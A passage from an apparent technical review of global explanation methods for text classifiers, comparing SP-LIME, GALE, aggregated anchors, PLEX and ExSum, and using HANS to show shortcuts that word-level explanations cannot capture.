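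They also judge the gap between the two alternatives to be larger for the newsgroups than for sentiment. That comparison is weaker than one within a single task, because the highest and lowest possible scores on such tests depend on the model, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC*. In one example, two weighted sums of four features both output 1.0, and both have exactly correct attributions. The sum with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.75, while the one with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.90 because it relies on fewer features. This problem does not affect the finding that SP-LIME's score did worst on each task, because all the rankings for a task were tested on the same model and texts.

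As a second check, van der Linden and colleagues plotted the ten most important words for each of eight newsgroups, placing words with similar meanings close together. SP-LIME's score produced recognisable clusters for hockey, baseball and space, but other clusters consisted of a single common word or punctuation mark that ranked highly for several newsgroups. Average importance removed the common words but gave distinct clusters for only a minority of newsgroups, while homogeneity weighting gave distinct clusters for most. This is weaker evidence for homogeneity weighting than the removal test, because the method is designed to favour words that belong to one class.

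The removal test starts at the top of the ranking, so it reveals little about whether words at the bottom are safe to ignore. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a reason for caution. SHAP is another popular attribution method, which averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. The paper constructs a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every point in the data. SHAP also evaluates the function on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the function's behaviour there can cancel out the feature's effect. The proof concerns SHAP, but LIME also runs classifiers on unnatural inputs, namely sentences with words missing.

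### Later comparisons

Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, repeated the removal test on a different task. Their classifier reads the abstract of a paper related to COVID-19 and predicts whether the paper will be highly cited. They deleted up to ten words in order of importance and measured the area under the resulting curve:

| Ranking | Area |
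|---|---|
| The classifier's own score for each word | 0.50 |
| Average importance from LIME | 0.48 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.33 |
| Importance in a decision tree fitted to imitate the classifier | 0.27 |
| SP-LIME's importance | 0.26 |
| Random order | 0 |

SP-LIME's score again did much worse than the average of the same LIME weights, but this time it clearly beat random deletion, so its near-failure in the 2019 experiments does not hold in general.

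The classifier in this study is also unusually well suited to averaging word importance across abstracts. It turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and applies a logistic regression to the result. Dvořáčková and colleagues prove that the log-odds it gives an abstract are exactly the average of the log-odds it would give each word alone. Each word therefore pushes the prediction in the same direction in every abstract, which is close to what average importance assumes. Networks that take context into account don't necessarily behave this way. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* reports an advantage from pooling attributions by dialogue act, which also suggests that a word's influence can vary with its setting.

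Neither alternative from 2019 addresses the assumption about the size of attributions. *NormLime* (2019) offers one way to address it, by averaging a word's absolute weights after adjusting each for the other weights in the same explanation. A Lithuanian master's thesis, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (Zokaitytė, 2025), describes a version that multiplies each weight by its share of the explanation's total. A weight of 0.20 then contributes 0.16 if the total is 0.25, but only 0.04 if the total is 1.00.

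Zokaitytė compared these scores on three tabular datasets, on diabetes, credit risk and forest types. SP-LIME's importance and average importance produced identical falls in accuracy for all six classifiers. This makes sense because every feature in a table can appear in every explanation. The average is then the sum divided by a constant, and the square root in SP-LIME's importance doesn't change the order. The two rankings differ for text because most words are absent from most documents.

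The effect of homogeneity weighting again depended on the task. Compared with average importance, it caused larger falls in accuracy for both forest-type classifiers (seven classes) and smaller falls for both diabetes classifiers (two classes). The forest result deserves some caution because, for one of those classifiers, a random order caused larger falls than either score.

### What the scores change in a selection

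A wrong importance score can make SP-LIME's greedy algorithm pick the wrong document. Suppose the algorithm has one pick left, and the only uncovered words are "the" in one review and "riveting" in another. Under SP-LIME's importance scores, the review with "the" adds 2.0 and the review with "riveting" adds 1.2, so the algorithm picks the review with "the". If it used average importance instead, the gains would be 0.01 and 0.36, and it would pick the review with "riveting".

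A single very common word does limited damage, because an early pick will probably cover it and covering it again adds nothing. Many fairly common words, such as "about", "which" and "really", are a larger risk. Ten explanations of six words each contain at most sixty different words, so a few dozen such words could fill much of the selection.

Better scores don't necessarily produce a more varied selection. In the earlier example with five reviews, SP-LIME picked A and B, which both show the classifier giving films lower scores for being boring. Average importance gives "dull", "tedious", "unpredictable" and "superb" scores of about 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.25, and the greedy algorithm still picks A and then B. If the classifier labels A, B and E negative and C and D positive, homogeneity weighting changes the scores to 0.90, 0.60, 0 and 0.32, and the algorithm again picks A and B. "Superb"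 drops from 0.70 to 0.32 because its attributions are spread over both classes, with a weight of 0.01 in the negative review A and 0.48 in the positive review D. "Dull" and "tedious" still have separate columns, and the two uses of "unpredictable" still share one.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested rankings of words. They did not run SP-LIME with the new scores, compare the documents it would select, or check whether those documents show different modes. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee good weights for coverage. The removal test uses only the order of the words, so it gives the same result with or without SP-LIME's square root, even though the root can change which documents SP-LIME selects. Zokaitytė found such a difference between ranking and weights in a logistic regression on the diabetes data, whose true coefficients are known. SP-LIME's importance and average importance ranked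 the features identically, but the sizes of the average scores matched the coefficients much more closely.

The test also compares words only within each document. It can show that "riveting" matters more than "the" in a review that contains both, but not whether a coverage score should give more weight to a word that decides four predictions or to one that slightly affects 400. Designing a coverage score requires that choice, and the right choice depends on whether the reader wants to understand typical predictions or find rare faults.

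The choice of score matters more in a larger collection. If "the" appears in the explanation of every review with the same weight, increasing the collection from 1,000 to 100,000 reviews multiplies its SP-LIME importance by ten, while the importance of a word that appears in only one review stays the same. Average importance does not grow this way, but a larger collection also has more words that occur only once, and the average for each of these words comes from a single LIME explanation, which is subject to sampling noise. These scores can also combine other kinds of local explanation, and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) applies them to anchors, which are short sets of words that are nearly enough on their own to determine a prediction.

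## Aggregated anchors: the cost of explaining a large collection

SP-LIME and GALE both need a local explanation of every document before they can rank a word, and each explanation takes thousands of model runs. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld aggregate anchors instead of LIME's weights. They cut the computation time from hours to minutes, partly by skipping rare words, but these words may be the only visible sign of a rare mode.

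### What an anchor is

An anchor is a set of words in a document that makes the model's prediction nearly certain, whatever happens to the other words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example "This movie is not bad", which a neural network labels positive. The network gives the same label to almost every altered version that keeps "not" and "bad", so these two words are an anchor. Formally, let f(x) be the label of document x, and let z be a randomly altered copy of x that keeps the words in A. Then A is an anchor if

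P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the anchor's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95. Among the qualifying sets, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of texts it applies to. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, show a restaurant review with the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The anchor's precision is 0.97, and its coverage is 0.12 because 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words.

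Anchors are easier to compare across documents than LIME's weights. If LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "not bad", a reader may wrongly expect the same in "not good". An anchor applies only to documents that contain all its words, and a reader can check any document for them.

However, anchors can differ even when the model behaves the same way. By default, the software replaces each word outside the candidate anchor with a placeholder half the time. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If a review contains "very" five times, all five are replaced in only 1 of 32 copies, so "good" alone has a precision of 97% and the anchor omits "very". With four occurrences, the precision of "good" alone is 94%, and the anchor needs both words. Lopardo and colleagues also found that when a classifier is very confident, many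 anchors qualify and the software picks among them more or less at random.

### From anchors to a list of words

Mor and colleagues consider only single words. They call a word in a document an anchor if keeping it is enough to preserve the prediction with high probability when the rest of the document changes. They make these changes by masking words and using DistilBERT, a small language model, to fill the gaps with plausible alternatives. For each class, they then count how often each word is an anchor and how often it is not.

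They turned these counts into rankings with SP-LIME's square root, GALE's two scores and a new score of their own. The new score assumes that some anchors are mistakes, and that mistaken anchors follow the same word frequencies as ordinary text. In the experiments they set the share of mistakes to one half, which gives:

score = 2 × (word's share of all anchors) − (word's share of all non-anchors)

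The table applies three of the scores to invented counts from a class with 1,000 anchors and 60,000 non-anchors.

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Square root | Average | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 40 | 3,960 | 6.3 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| "riveting" | 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.060 |
| a misspelling | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

As before, the square root favours "the" and the average favours the misspelling, whereas the new score puts "riveting" first.

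Mor and colleagues tested the rankings on tweets and Amazon reviews of up to 200 characters, mainly with DeBERTa, a language model they trained as a classifier. They deleted the 20 highest-ranked words for a class wherever they occurred and measured the fall in that class's probability. The new score produced the steepest initial fall, the square root and homogeneity weighting did about as well overall, and the average did worst. In the GALE experiments the average had clearly beaten the square root, probably because GALE's test deletes words from every document, whereas this one leaves a document unchanged if it contains none of the 20 words. The average produced lists of rare words, such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" for toy reviews, so deleting them had little effect here.

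They also checked whether the classifiers treat similar words alike. They added a short sentence containing a top-ranked word to every document of the opposite class, then repeated the test with a word of similar meaning. Saying that the writer was "disappointed" with a game reduced accuracy by 32%, while "unsatisfied" reduced it by 2%. In tweets about the coronavirus, "crisis" reduced accuracy by 62% and "situation" by 2%. They wrote the sentences by hand and reported only eight pairs, but the gaps are large. For these classifiers, merging such synonyms before comparing explanations would hide real differences.

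The result is a ranked list of words for each class. This is a global explanation but not an ensemble explanation, because it contains no selected documents.

### The speed-ups

Running the public anchor software on 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days. More efficient code brought this down to a little over an hour. They then made these changes to the method:

| Change | Effect on time | Effect on quality |
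|---|---|---|
| Skip a word if it could not reach the top 20 even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors | 30–40% less | Small risk, because the scores used for the comparison are provisional |
| Let DistilBERT choose from 50 replacement words instead of 500 | Less | Consistently better |
| Accept less statistical certainty that a word is an anchor | Less | Usually better, slightly worse for one class |
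| Lower the precision threshold, to no less than 0.55, for words that have often been anchors | Less | The largest loss of any single change |
| Ignore very common words, and words that occur fewer than five times | Considerably less | Negligible loss |

The program also keeps a provisional list of the top 20 words as it works through the documents, so a user can stop early. It reached a good list up to 30 times faster than the plain method. With all the changes combined, the deletion scores were generally a little lower, and about 80% of the top words stayed the same.

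Less careful sampling can improve the result. Mor and colleagues suggest that aggregation compensates for it, since errors about single occurrences matter less when a score combines many of them. An ensemble explanation lacks this protection because it shows a reader a few individual explanations, each of which has to be right by itself. Skipping words also leaves many documents only partly explained, so a selection method would have incomplete explanations to choose from.

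An ensemble therefore needs to explain each document faster. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) finds individual anchors faster by reusing earlier work. It stores a rough, general rule for each document it explains. When a similar document arrives, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new document, for example "best" with "nice", and then adds words until the rule is precise enough. For Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the average time per film review fell from 513 seconds to 59. The anchors grew from 4.3 words to 5.4, and their average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The speedup was smaller for a 2-billion-parameter model, about 3 to 4.6 times.

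At those speeds, explaining 100,000 reviews on the same four-GPU server would take about 68 days instead of 594. Reuse may also make the explanations look more alike than the behaviours they describe, because each new search starts from an old answer. Yu and colleagues measured precision, coverage and length, which would not reveal this.

### The cost in general

If a method makes N altered copies of each of n documents, it runs the model n × N times. With 100,000 documents and LIME's default of 5,000 copies, that is 500 million runs. A small classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second would need almost six days, and a larger model that handles ten a second would need about 19 months.

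Longer documents also increase N. *Focus-LIME* (2026) notes that the number of copies has to grow with the number of features for LIME's weighted sum to be stable. It first uses a model that takes less compute to discard the irrelevant parts of a long text, so that the main model only has to test the rest. This should work as long as the two models rely on the same parts. If the main model has a mode that the filtering model lacks, the filter could remove the evidence for it.

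PLEX, by Rahulamathavan and colleagues, almost entirely avoids the altered copies of a sentence that LIME and SHAP need. Models such as BERT represent a sentence internally with one list of numbers for the whole and one for each word. PLEX trains a small network to transform these lists so that the similarity between a word's list and the sentence's list matches the word's LIME or SHAP value. After training, explaining a new sentence takes a single run of the model.

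The training examples still need ordinary explanations for about 400 sentences per class. With two classes and 5,000 copies per sentence, that comes to 4 million runs. Adding one run for each of the 100,000 documents gives 4.1 million, less than 1% of the original 500 million. Using a BERT model with 110 million parameters, Rahulamathavan and colleagues measured 41 seconds to explain a 30-word sentence with 4,096 copies and 0.55 seconds with PLEX. At those speeds, 100,000 such sentences would take 47 days with copies, or 15 hours with PLEX plus about seven hours of preparation.

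Deleting the words that PLEX ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as deleting LIME's. Their rankings matched less well on individual sentences. In the emotion classification task, the top word was the same almost 80% of the time, but the top three words overlapped by only about 50%. In an ensemble, a selection method that compares short lists of words could therefore count PLEX's errors as differences between modes. PLEX also needs the model's internal representations, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold.

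Explaining fewer documents also reduces the number of runs. Sangroya and colleagues designed Guided-LIME to choose which documents to explain before explaining any. It converts each column of a table to zeros and ones, then uses formal concept analysis to find rules of the form "rows with this property usually have that one". It keeps rows that follow the strongest rules without repeating each other, and passes only those to SP-LIME. Explaining 500 documents this way would take 2.5 million runs, 200 times fewer than explaining all 100,000.

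Sangroya and colleagues tested Guided-LIME with random forests on three tabular datasets, but reported no timings. They added columns of random values and counted how often an explanation ranked one of them first or second. This happened less often with Guided-LIME than when SP-LIME drew its rows at random. They also measured how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy, and did the same for its surrogates. On the average version of this measure, Guided-LIME was closer to the classifier than random rows were on all three datasets, but explaining every row came closer still. This is weak evidence of similar behaviour, since two models can be equally well calibrated and still disagree about individual cases.

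Neither test shows whether the chosen rows cover different modes. Guided-LIME selects rows using only the data, so it can't identify which ones the model treats differently. It also favours rows that follow strong rules, which may make exceptions less likely to be chosen. On text, the thousands of word columns would make the number of possible rules very large, a problem that Sangroya and colleagues already mention for tables.

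*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* presents an algorithm that queries the model directly, without explaining any documents, to find a small set of features that largely determines the label across all inputs. The number of queries depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, not on the size of a collection. But the algorithm assumes a fixed list of features that vary independently, which words in a sentence don't do. It also returns one set of features for the whole model, so it can't represent separate modes with separate explanations.

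### What a sample misses

Suppose a mode governs a share p of the documents. A random sample of m documents contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)^m. If the mode governs one document per thousand, a sample of 500 has no example with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. For a 95% chance of at least one example, (1 − p)^m must be at most 0.05, which requires roughly 3/p documents.

| Share of documents | Chance that 500 miss the mode | Chance that 3,000 miss it | Documents needed for a 95% chance of one example |
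|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | almost zero | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 74% | about 30,000 |

Later experiments on tabular data found that 500 explanations were enough for a good selection, but the first column of percentages shows how much a sample of that size can leave out. Finding several rare modes takes a larger sample than finding one. If ten modes each govern one document in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 documents has only about a 60% chance of including all ten, assuming the modes occur independently. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 5,300 documents.

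One example is also little to go on. For a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples of a mode that occurs in one document in a thousand, you need about 9,200 documents. Ignoring words that occur fewer than five times also makes rare modes hard to detect. If such a mode depends on a word that appears once in each document that shows the mode, the word will appear about once in every two samples of 500 documents, so the rule will almost always discard it.

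The same calculation applies to PLEX, although it explains every document. If its 800 training sentences for a two-class task are a random sample, there is a 45% chance that they include no example of a mode that occurs once in a thousand sentences. PLEX would then have to explain that mode using what it had learned from other modes.

Even when a sample contains an example of a rare mode, the selection may leave it out. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick to anchors by choosing the set of anchors that covers the most inputs. On two tabular datasets, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the inputs. At similar coverage, each anchor chosen from a sample of 3,000 documents would add 150 documents on average. An anchor for a one-in-a-thousand mode would add about three, so it would almost certainly not be chosen. SP-LIME might pick the example if its vocabulary is unusual,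 but probably not if the mode only uses common words in an unusual way.

### Three separate limits

Faster hardware helps most directly with computing the explanations. A thousandfold increase in speed would reduce six days of LIME runs to about eight minutes. Better algorithms such as PLEX have a similar effect.

Faster hardware helps only partly with finding rare modes. If it makes it practical to explain all 100,000 documents, there is no need to sample, and a one-in-a-thousand mode will have about 100 explained examples. The selection method still has to group those examples together. If no document in the collection triggers a mode, faster hardware can't reveal it, and someone has to collect or write new documents.

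The reader's budget B does not depend on hardware, but it is more limiting if larger models have more modes. In the SP-LIME experiment on improving a classifier, people took 3.6 minutes to work through ten explanations. At that pace, reading the 3,000 explanations needed for a good chance of seeing one rare example would take 18 hours.

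## Inference by word overlap: modes that a list of words cannot separate

A set of explanations can only reveal modes that its units can express, even if there is enough computing power to explain every document. Some modes depend on how the words of one sentence relate to those of another, so no single word represents them. Well-documented examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

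### Three shortcuts and BERT's results

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a test set built around three shortcuts that a model might use for this task. Each shortcut assumes that a premise implies certain sentences made from its own words. The table gives an example where each shortcut fails, along with the accuracy of BERT trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs.

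| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly implies | Example where this is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
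| Constituent | Any complete grammatical part of it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs, where the shortcuts usually work. MNLI's training data contain 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so a model that uses it makes few mistakes on them. HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. Three linguists who judged a sample were right 97% of the time. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time, but they did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts gave the right answer, so the shortcuts probably did not cause their mistakes.

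Later models do better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) measured an overall accuracy of 52% for BERT and 82% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and cites 75% for the older GPT-3.5. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that all six models it tested from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families did poorly with no worked examples in the prompt and much better with even one. The larger models generally beat the smaller ones. Current models are much stronger than any of these and would probably score higher.

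Overall accuracy can mislead, though. A model that always answers "implied" gets 50%, and the BERT models that Min and colleagues trained gave that answer for about 95% of the pairs. A model can also score higher by rejecting more pairs of every kind. When Min and colleagues added diagrams of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS rose from 82% to 87%, but its accuracy on MNLI fell from 91% to 75% because it rejected pairs more often.

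### One shortcut or three?

HANS can show that a model behaves as if it used a shortcut, but not how many separate shortcuts it uses. The three shortcuts it tests for are nested, because every constituent is an unbroken run of words in the premise, and every such run contains only words from it. A model that used only lexical overlap would therefore accept every pair in HANS, as would a model with three separate rules.

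One of the models that McCoy and colleagues tested has no access to word order, so lexical overlap is the only one of the three shortcuts it could use. This model got between 1% and 3% of the pairs right in each category where the shortcuts fail.

BERT has access to word order, and its results are less even. It did worse on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, although constituents are a special case of subsequences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence examples may be harder, or that BERT follows a general rule with some exceptions. Its accuracy also varied within categories. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but was right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

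Retraining seems to have produced another mode. After the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT got nearly every HANS pair right. In a variant of this experiment, they left out pairs in which a passive premise implies the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT then labelled every such pair "not implied". Many of the remaining passive examples had that label, so BERT may have learned to give it to any pair with a passive premise.

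An ensemble explanation of BERT should help a reader decide whether the model has one mode or three or four. It would need one example for each mode.

### No column for overlap

A bag of words cannot represent any of the three shortcuts. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Both pairs contain the same words, so they have the same value in every column.

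LIME's way of deleting words makes this worse. LIME explains one text at a time, so the simplest way to apply it here is to join the premise and the hypothesis. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word, so removing "doctor" from the premise also removes it from the hypothesis. The words left in the hypothesis all still appear in the premise. A classifier that relied only on word overlap would therefore give the same answer for every shortened copy, and LIME would give every word a weight of zero.

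The same happens with a classifier that relies only on the subsequence shortcut. If the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words in the premise, it remains one after a word is deleted from both sentences (ignoring capital letters). For "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", the two classifiers would get the same explanation, containing no words. SP-LIME would have no words to cover, and comparing such explanations, however many, would not reveal which classifier produced them.

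BERT doesn't follow either rule perfectly, so its explanations would contain some nonzero weights. But these would reflect whatever else affects its output, such as the word "if" or the strangeness of a sentence with no verb. A shortcut that accounts for most of its answers on HANS could be almost absent from the explanations.

### Giving each occurrence its own column

The obvious fix is to use the LIME setting that treats each occurrence of a word separately, so that LIME can delete "doctor" from the premise and keep it in the hypothesis. LIME's documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order, and BERT is one of them. The explanation library ferret already runs LIME this way.

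With this setting, the software replaces each word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of removing it. This matters a great deal for a classifier that compares two sentences. The table shows how a pure lexical overlap classifier would treat the pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" if only the two occurrences of "doctor" could change, with 1 meaning "implied".

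| "doctor" in the premise | "doctor" in the hypothesis | Output if missing words are removed | Output if a placeholder replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | 1 |
| Missing | Present | 0 | 0 |
| Present | Missing | 1 | 0 |
| Missing | Missing | 1 | 1 |
| **Best-fitting weights** | | **+0.5 and −0.5** | **0 and 0** |

If the software removed the words, a weighted sum fitted equally to all four versions would give "doctor" a weight of +0.5 in the premise and −0.5 in the hypothesis. A reader might conclude that mentioning a doctor in the hypothesis counts against implication, although this classifier treats all nouns alike. With the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", both weights are zero, because the output depends only on whether the two sentences match, and a weighted sum of single occurrences cannot express that. Replacing "doctor" in only one sentence, whichever it is, leaves the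 hypothesis with a word that the premise lacks. LIME's actual weights would differ somewhat, because it varies all the words and gives more influence to copies close to the original.

Treating each occurrence of a word separately does reveal the effect of word order in simpler cases, such as when a classifier reacts to "not" only at the start of a review. However, the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, warns that features tied to positions can make explanations noisier and require more altered copies of the text. It offers pairs of neighbouring words as a compromise. A pair such as "paid by" can recur in many texts and help identify a passive sentence, but it doesn't record whether the hypothesis repeats the premise's words.

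Positions still don't line up across texts, which is the larger problem for an ensemble. The R version of LIME has an option that attaches a position to each word. "Actor" is the seventh word in "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the eighth in "The kind doctor was paid by the actor". The two would therefore go into different columns, and SP-LIME would count the second explanation as new, although the classifier probably treats them the same way.

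The Python package avoids the mismatch by discarding the positions again. Judging from its source code, LIME names the columns of the explanation matrix by word only and adds the weights that share a name. If "doctor" had a weight of +0.5 in the premise and −0.5 in the hypothesis, the matrix would record zero. A user could turn on the word-order setting, see word order in each explanation, and still get a selection that ignores it.

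### Deleting sentences instead of words

Using larger units also keeps some of the context. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, argue for deleting whole sentences, because deleting single words creates texts unlike anything the classifier saw in training. They imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of natural text perfectly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. If an explanation method deletes "was" from "The food was nice", the classifier's answer flips, and "was" appears to carry the sentiment. The explanation would describe how the classifier behaves on broken sentences that nobody intends to give it.

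To find out whether this happens in practice, they took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and made two altered versions of each, one with a random sentence deleted and one with as many random words deleted as that sentence contained. BERT represents each passage internally as a list of numbers. They measured how far, on average, the lists for the altered passages would have to move to match the distribution of the lists for the originals. The distance was 8.6 for deleted words and 4.1 for deleted sentences.

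In a second test, they deleted either one sentence or five words from passages and trained random forests to tell the altered passages from the originals using only these internal representations. For BERT, the random forest was right 81% of the time when words were missing and 57% when a sentence was missing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Five missing words were therefore easier to detect than a missing sentence, even though sentences in a similar collection averaged about 27 words. The results were similar for reviews, news articles and Reddit comments. The main exception was RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, for which the random forest was still right 70% to 76% of the time when a sentence was missing.

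Removing whole sentences instead of single words also leaves far fewer combinations to try. A passage of 138 words has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible shortened copies if each word can be kept or removed. The same passage has about five sentences, which give only about 34 combinations, and 20 copies cover more than half of them.

Rychener and colleagues then tested whether sentence-based explanations identify the right part of a text. The models decided whether a passage contained the answer to a question, and the correct explanation was the sentence with the answer. Their method, GUTEK, fits a weighted sum to copies of the passage with a few sentences missing. For LIME, they added up the weights of the words in each sentence. The table shows how well each method found the correct sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

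| Method | Altered copies per passage | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 89 | 91 |
| LIME | 10 | 38 | 38 |
| LIME | 100 | 58 | 70 |
| Random choice | – | 25 | 25 |

GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 copies on a random subset of the passages. LIME did as well or better on a measure of how far the correct sentence's score stands out from the rest. The test favours GUTEK because the correct answers are sentences, and 1,000 copies is only a fifth of LIME's default. It also assumes that the models rely on the sentence with the answer, but they may rely partly on other clues. Still, the results support sentences as the better unit for long texts when only a limited number of model runs is practical. The researchers expect words to work better for short texts such as tweets.

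Explanations that select whole sentences don't help with HANS, where each example is only a premise and a hypothesis. Deleting either one removes the comparison the model is supposed to make, so such an explanation could show at most that both sentences matter.

Sentences also rarely recur, so SP-LIME's measure of redundancy fails. If no two reviews share a sentence, each review covers only its own columns, and adding one never reduces the value of adding another. SP-LIME would then pick the reviews with the highest individual scores. Its importance formula takes a square root, so a review whose weight is spread evenly over nine sentences would score three times as high as one with the same total weight on a single sentence. SP-LIME would therefore tend to pick long reviews, even if they all made the same complaint.

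### Units that people choose

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users decide which words belong together. In its main example, GPT-4o-mini correctly answers no when asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat.

Attributions for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show which facts in them mattered. The user then separated out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". The new attributions showed that the model relied on the facts that rule out a recommendation, and the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa computes this score with a removal test like the one for GALE and a second test that adds units instead. It plots the change in output against the percentage of words affected, so large units don't get an advantage by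 removing more text at once.

In a small study, ten people used the tool to create explanations. Four others, who all worked with AI, compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. They judged the human-made explanation the most helpful in 64% of comparisons, against 28% and 8% for the automatic ones. The judges rated how well each explanation informed them about the model's reasoning, so their ratings depend partly on how convincing the explanation looked.

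This approach is hard to extend to a large collection. Someone has to divide up every text, and two people may divide the same text differently, so a difference between two explanations may come from the people who made them. It also takes a lot of computation. For each altered prompt, CafGa estimates a probability from ten model responses. With the standard limit of just over 2,000 altered prompts, one explanation could take more than 20,000 responses, although the interactive version uses fewer to save time.

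### Meaning against recurrence

A larger unit of text gives more information about one prediction but is less useful for comparing predictions. In an example film review from Rychener and colleagues, the word "worst" counts heavily towards a negative rating. The full sentence shows that the reviewer was calling a character one of the worst villains in any film, not complaining about the screenplay. But if "worst" appears in one review in 20 and "villains" in one in 50, and the two words occur independently, a sample of 1,000 reviews would give about 50 entries in the column for "worst" and about one in a column for the combination. The exact sentence would probably never appear again.

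More data helps only partly. A collection of 100,000 reviews would contain about 100 with both words, but it would also contain many more combinations that occur only once. Somebody would still have to decide which combinations the model treats as equivalent.

Features that describe relations between the premise and the hypothesis could avoid the trade-off. One feature might record whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, a second whether they form an unbroken run there, and a third whether they form a complete grammatical part of it. Every sentence pair has a value for each feature, whatever its vocabulary, so explanations of different pairs would be comparable.

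Because the shortcuts are nested, the pair "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept" has a "yes" in all three columns, so it can't show on its own which relation the model relies on. A researcher would need pairs that differ in one column at a time. HANS supplies some of these, because McCoy and colleagues made sure that the pairs for each shortcut did not also fit a narrower one. Another test would be to change the wording but keep the meaning. If BERT stops accepting the pair when "slept" in the hypothesis becomes "was asleep", it probably relies on matching words.

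Relation columns can reveal only the shortcuts that a person or program has included. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for such features automatically, including ones that combine the premise with the hypothesis. The researchers trained BERT to avoid the shortcuts they found, then tested it on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy was 10% with ordinary training, 40% when it was trained to avoid shortcuts based on single words, and 54% when it was trained to avoid those found by *UNMASK*. The researchers attribute the difference between the last two figures to features that single words can't express. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the 40% comes from one random seed and the 54% is an average of three runs that varied widely.

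## ExSum: testing general claims drawn from single explanations

Even when texts share suitable units, an explanation of one text supports only a guess about others. People readily make such guesses, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites studies in which non-experts formed beliefs about a whole model from local explanations. An ensemble explanation encourages such guesses because each selected explanation is meant to represent a group of inputs. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) proposes a framework for stating a guess exactly and measuring how often it holds.

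In an example from ExSum, a review calls a film's plot shaky but its script "still memorable for some great one-liners". A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa correctly labels it positive. SHAP gives "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, "great" 0.37, "shaky" −0.39 and "for" only −0.02. A reader might conclude that the classifier relies on emotive words and ignores function words such as "for" and "the".

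Both conclusions do badly on the rest of the data. Only 3.1% of the words that the dataset's sentiment scores rate at least as positive as "memorable" have an attribution of 0.48 or more. The minimum would have to drop to −0.01 for 90% of them to meet it, and that would allow for words with no effect. If "ignores" means an attribution between −0.05 and 0.05, the classifier ignores function words only 64% of the time.

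### Rules and their scores

An ExSum rule consists of a condition that determines which word occurrences it applies to and a range of attributions that it predicts for them. The condition can refer to the word, the rest of the text or the model's output, so a rule might cover only long sentences or only uncertain predictions. The range can depend on the attributions of other words, as in a rule that the first word of a sentence has a higher attribution than any other.

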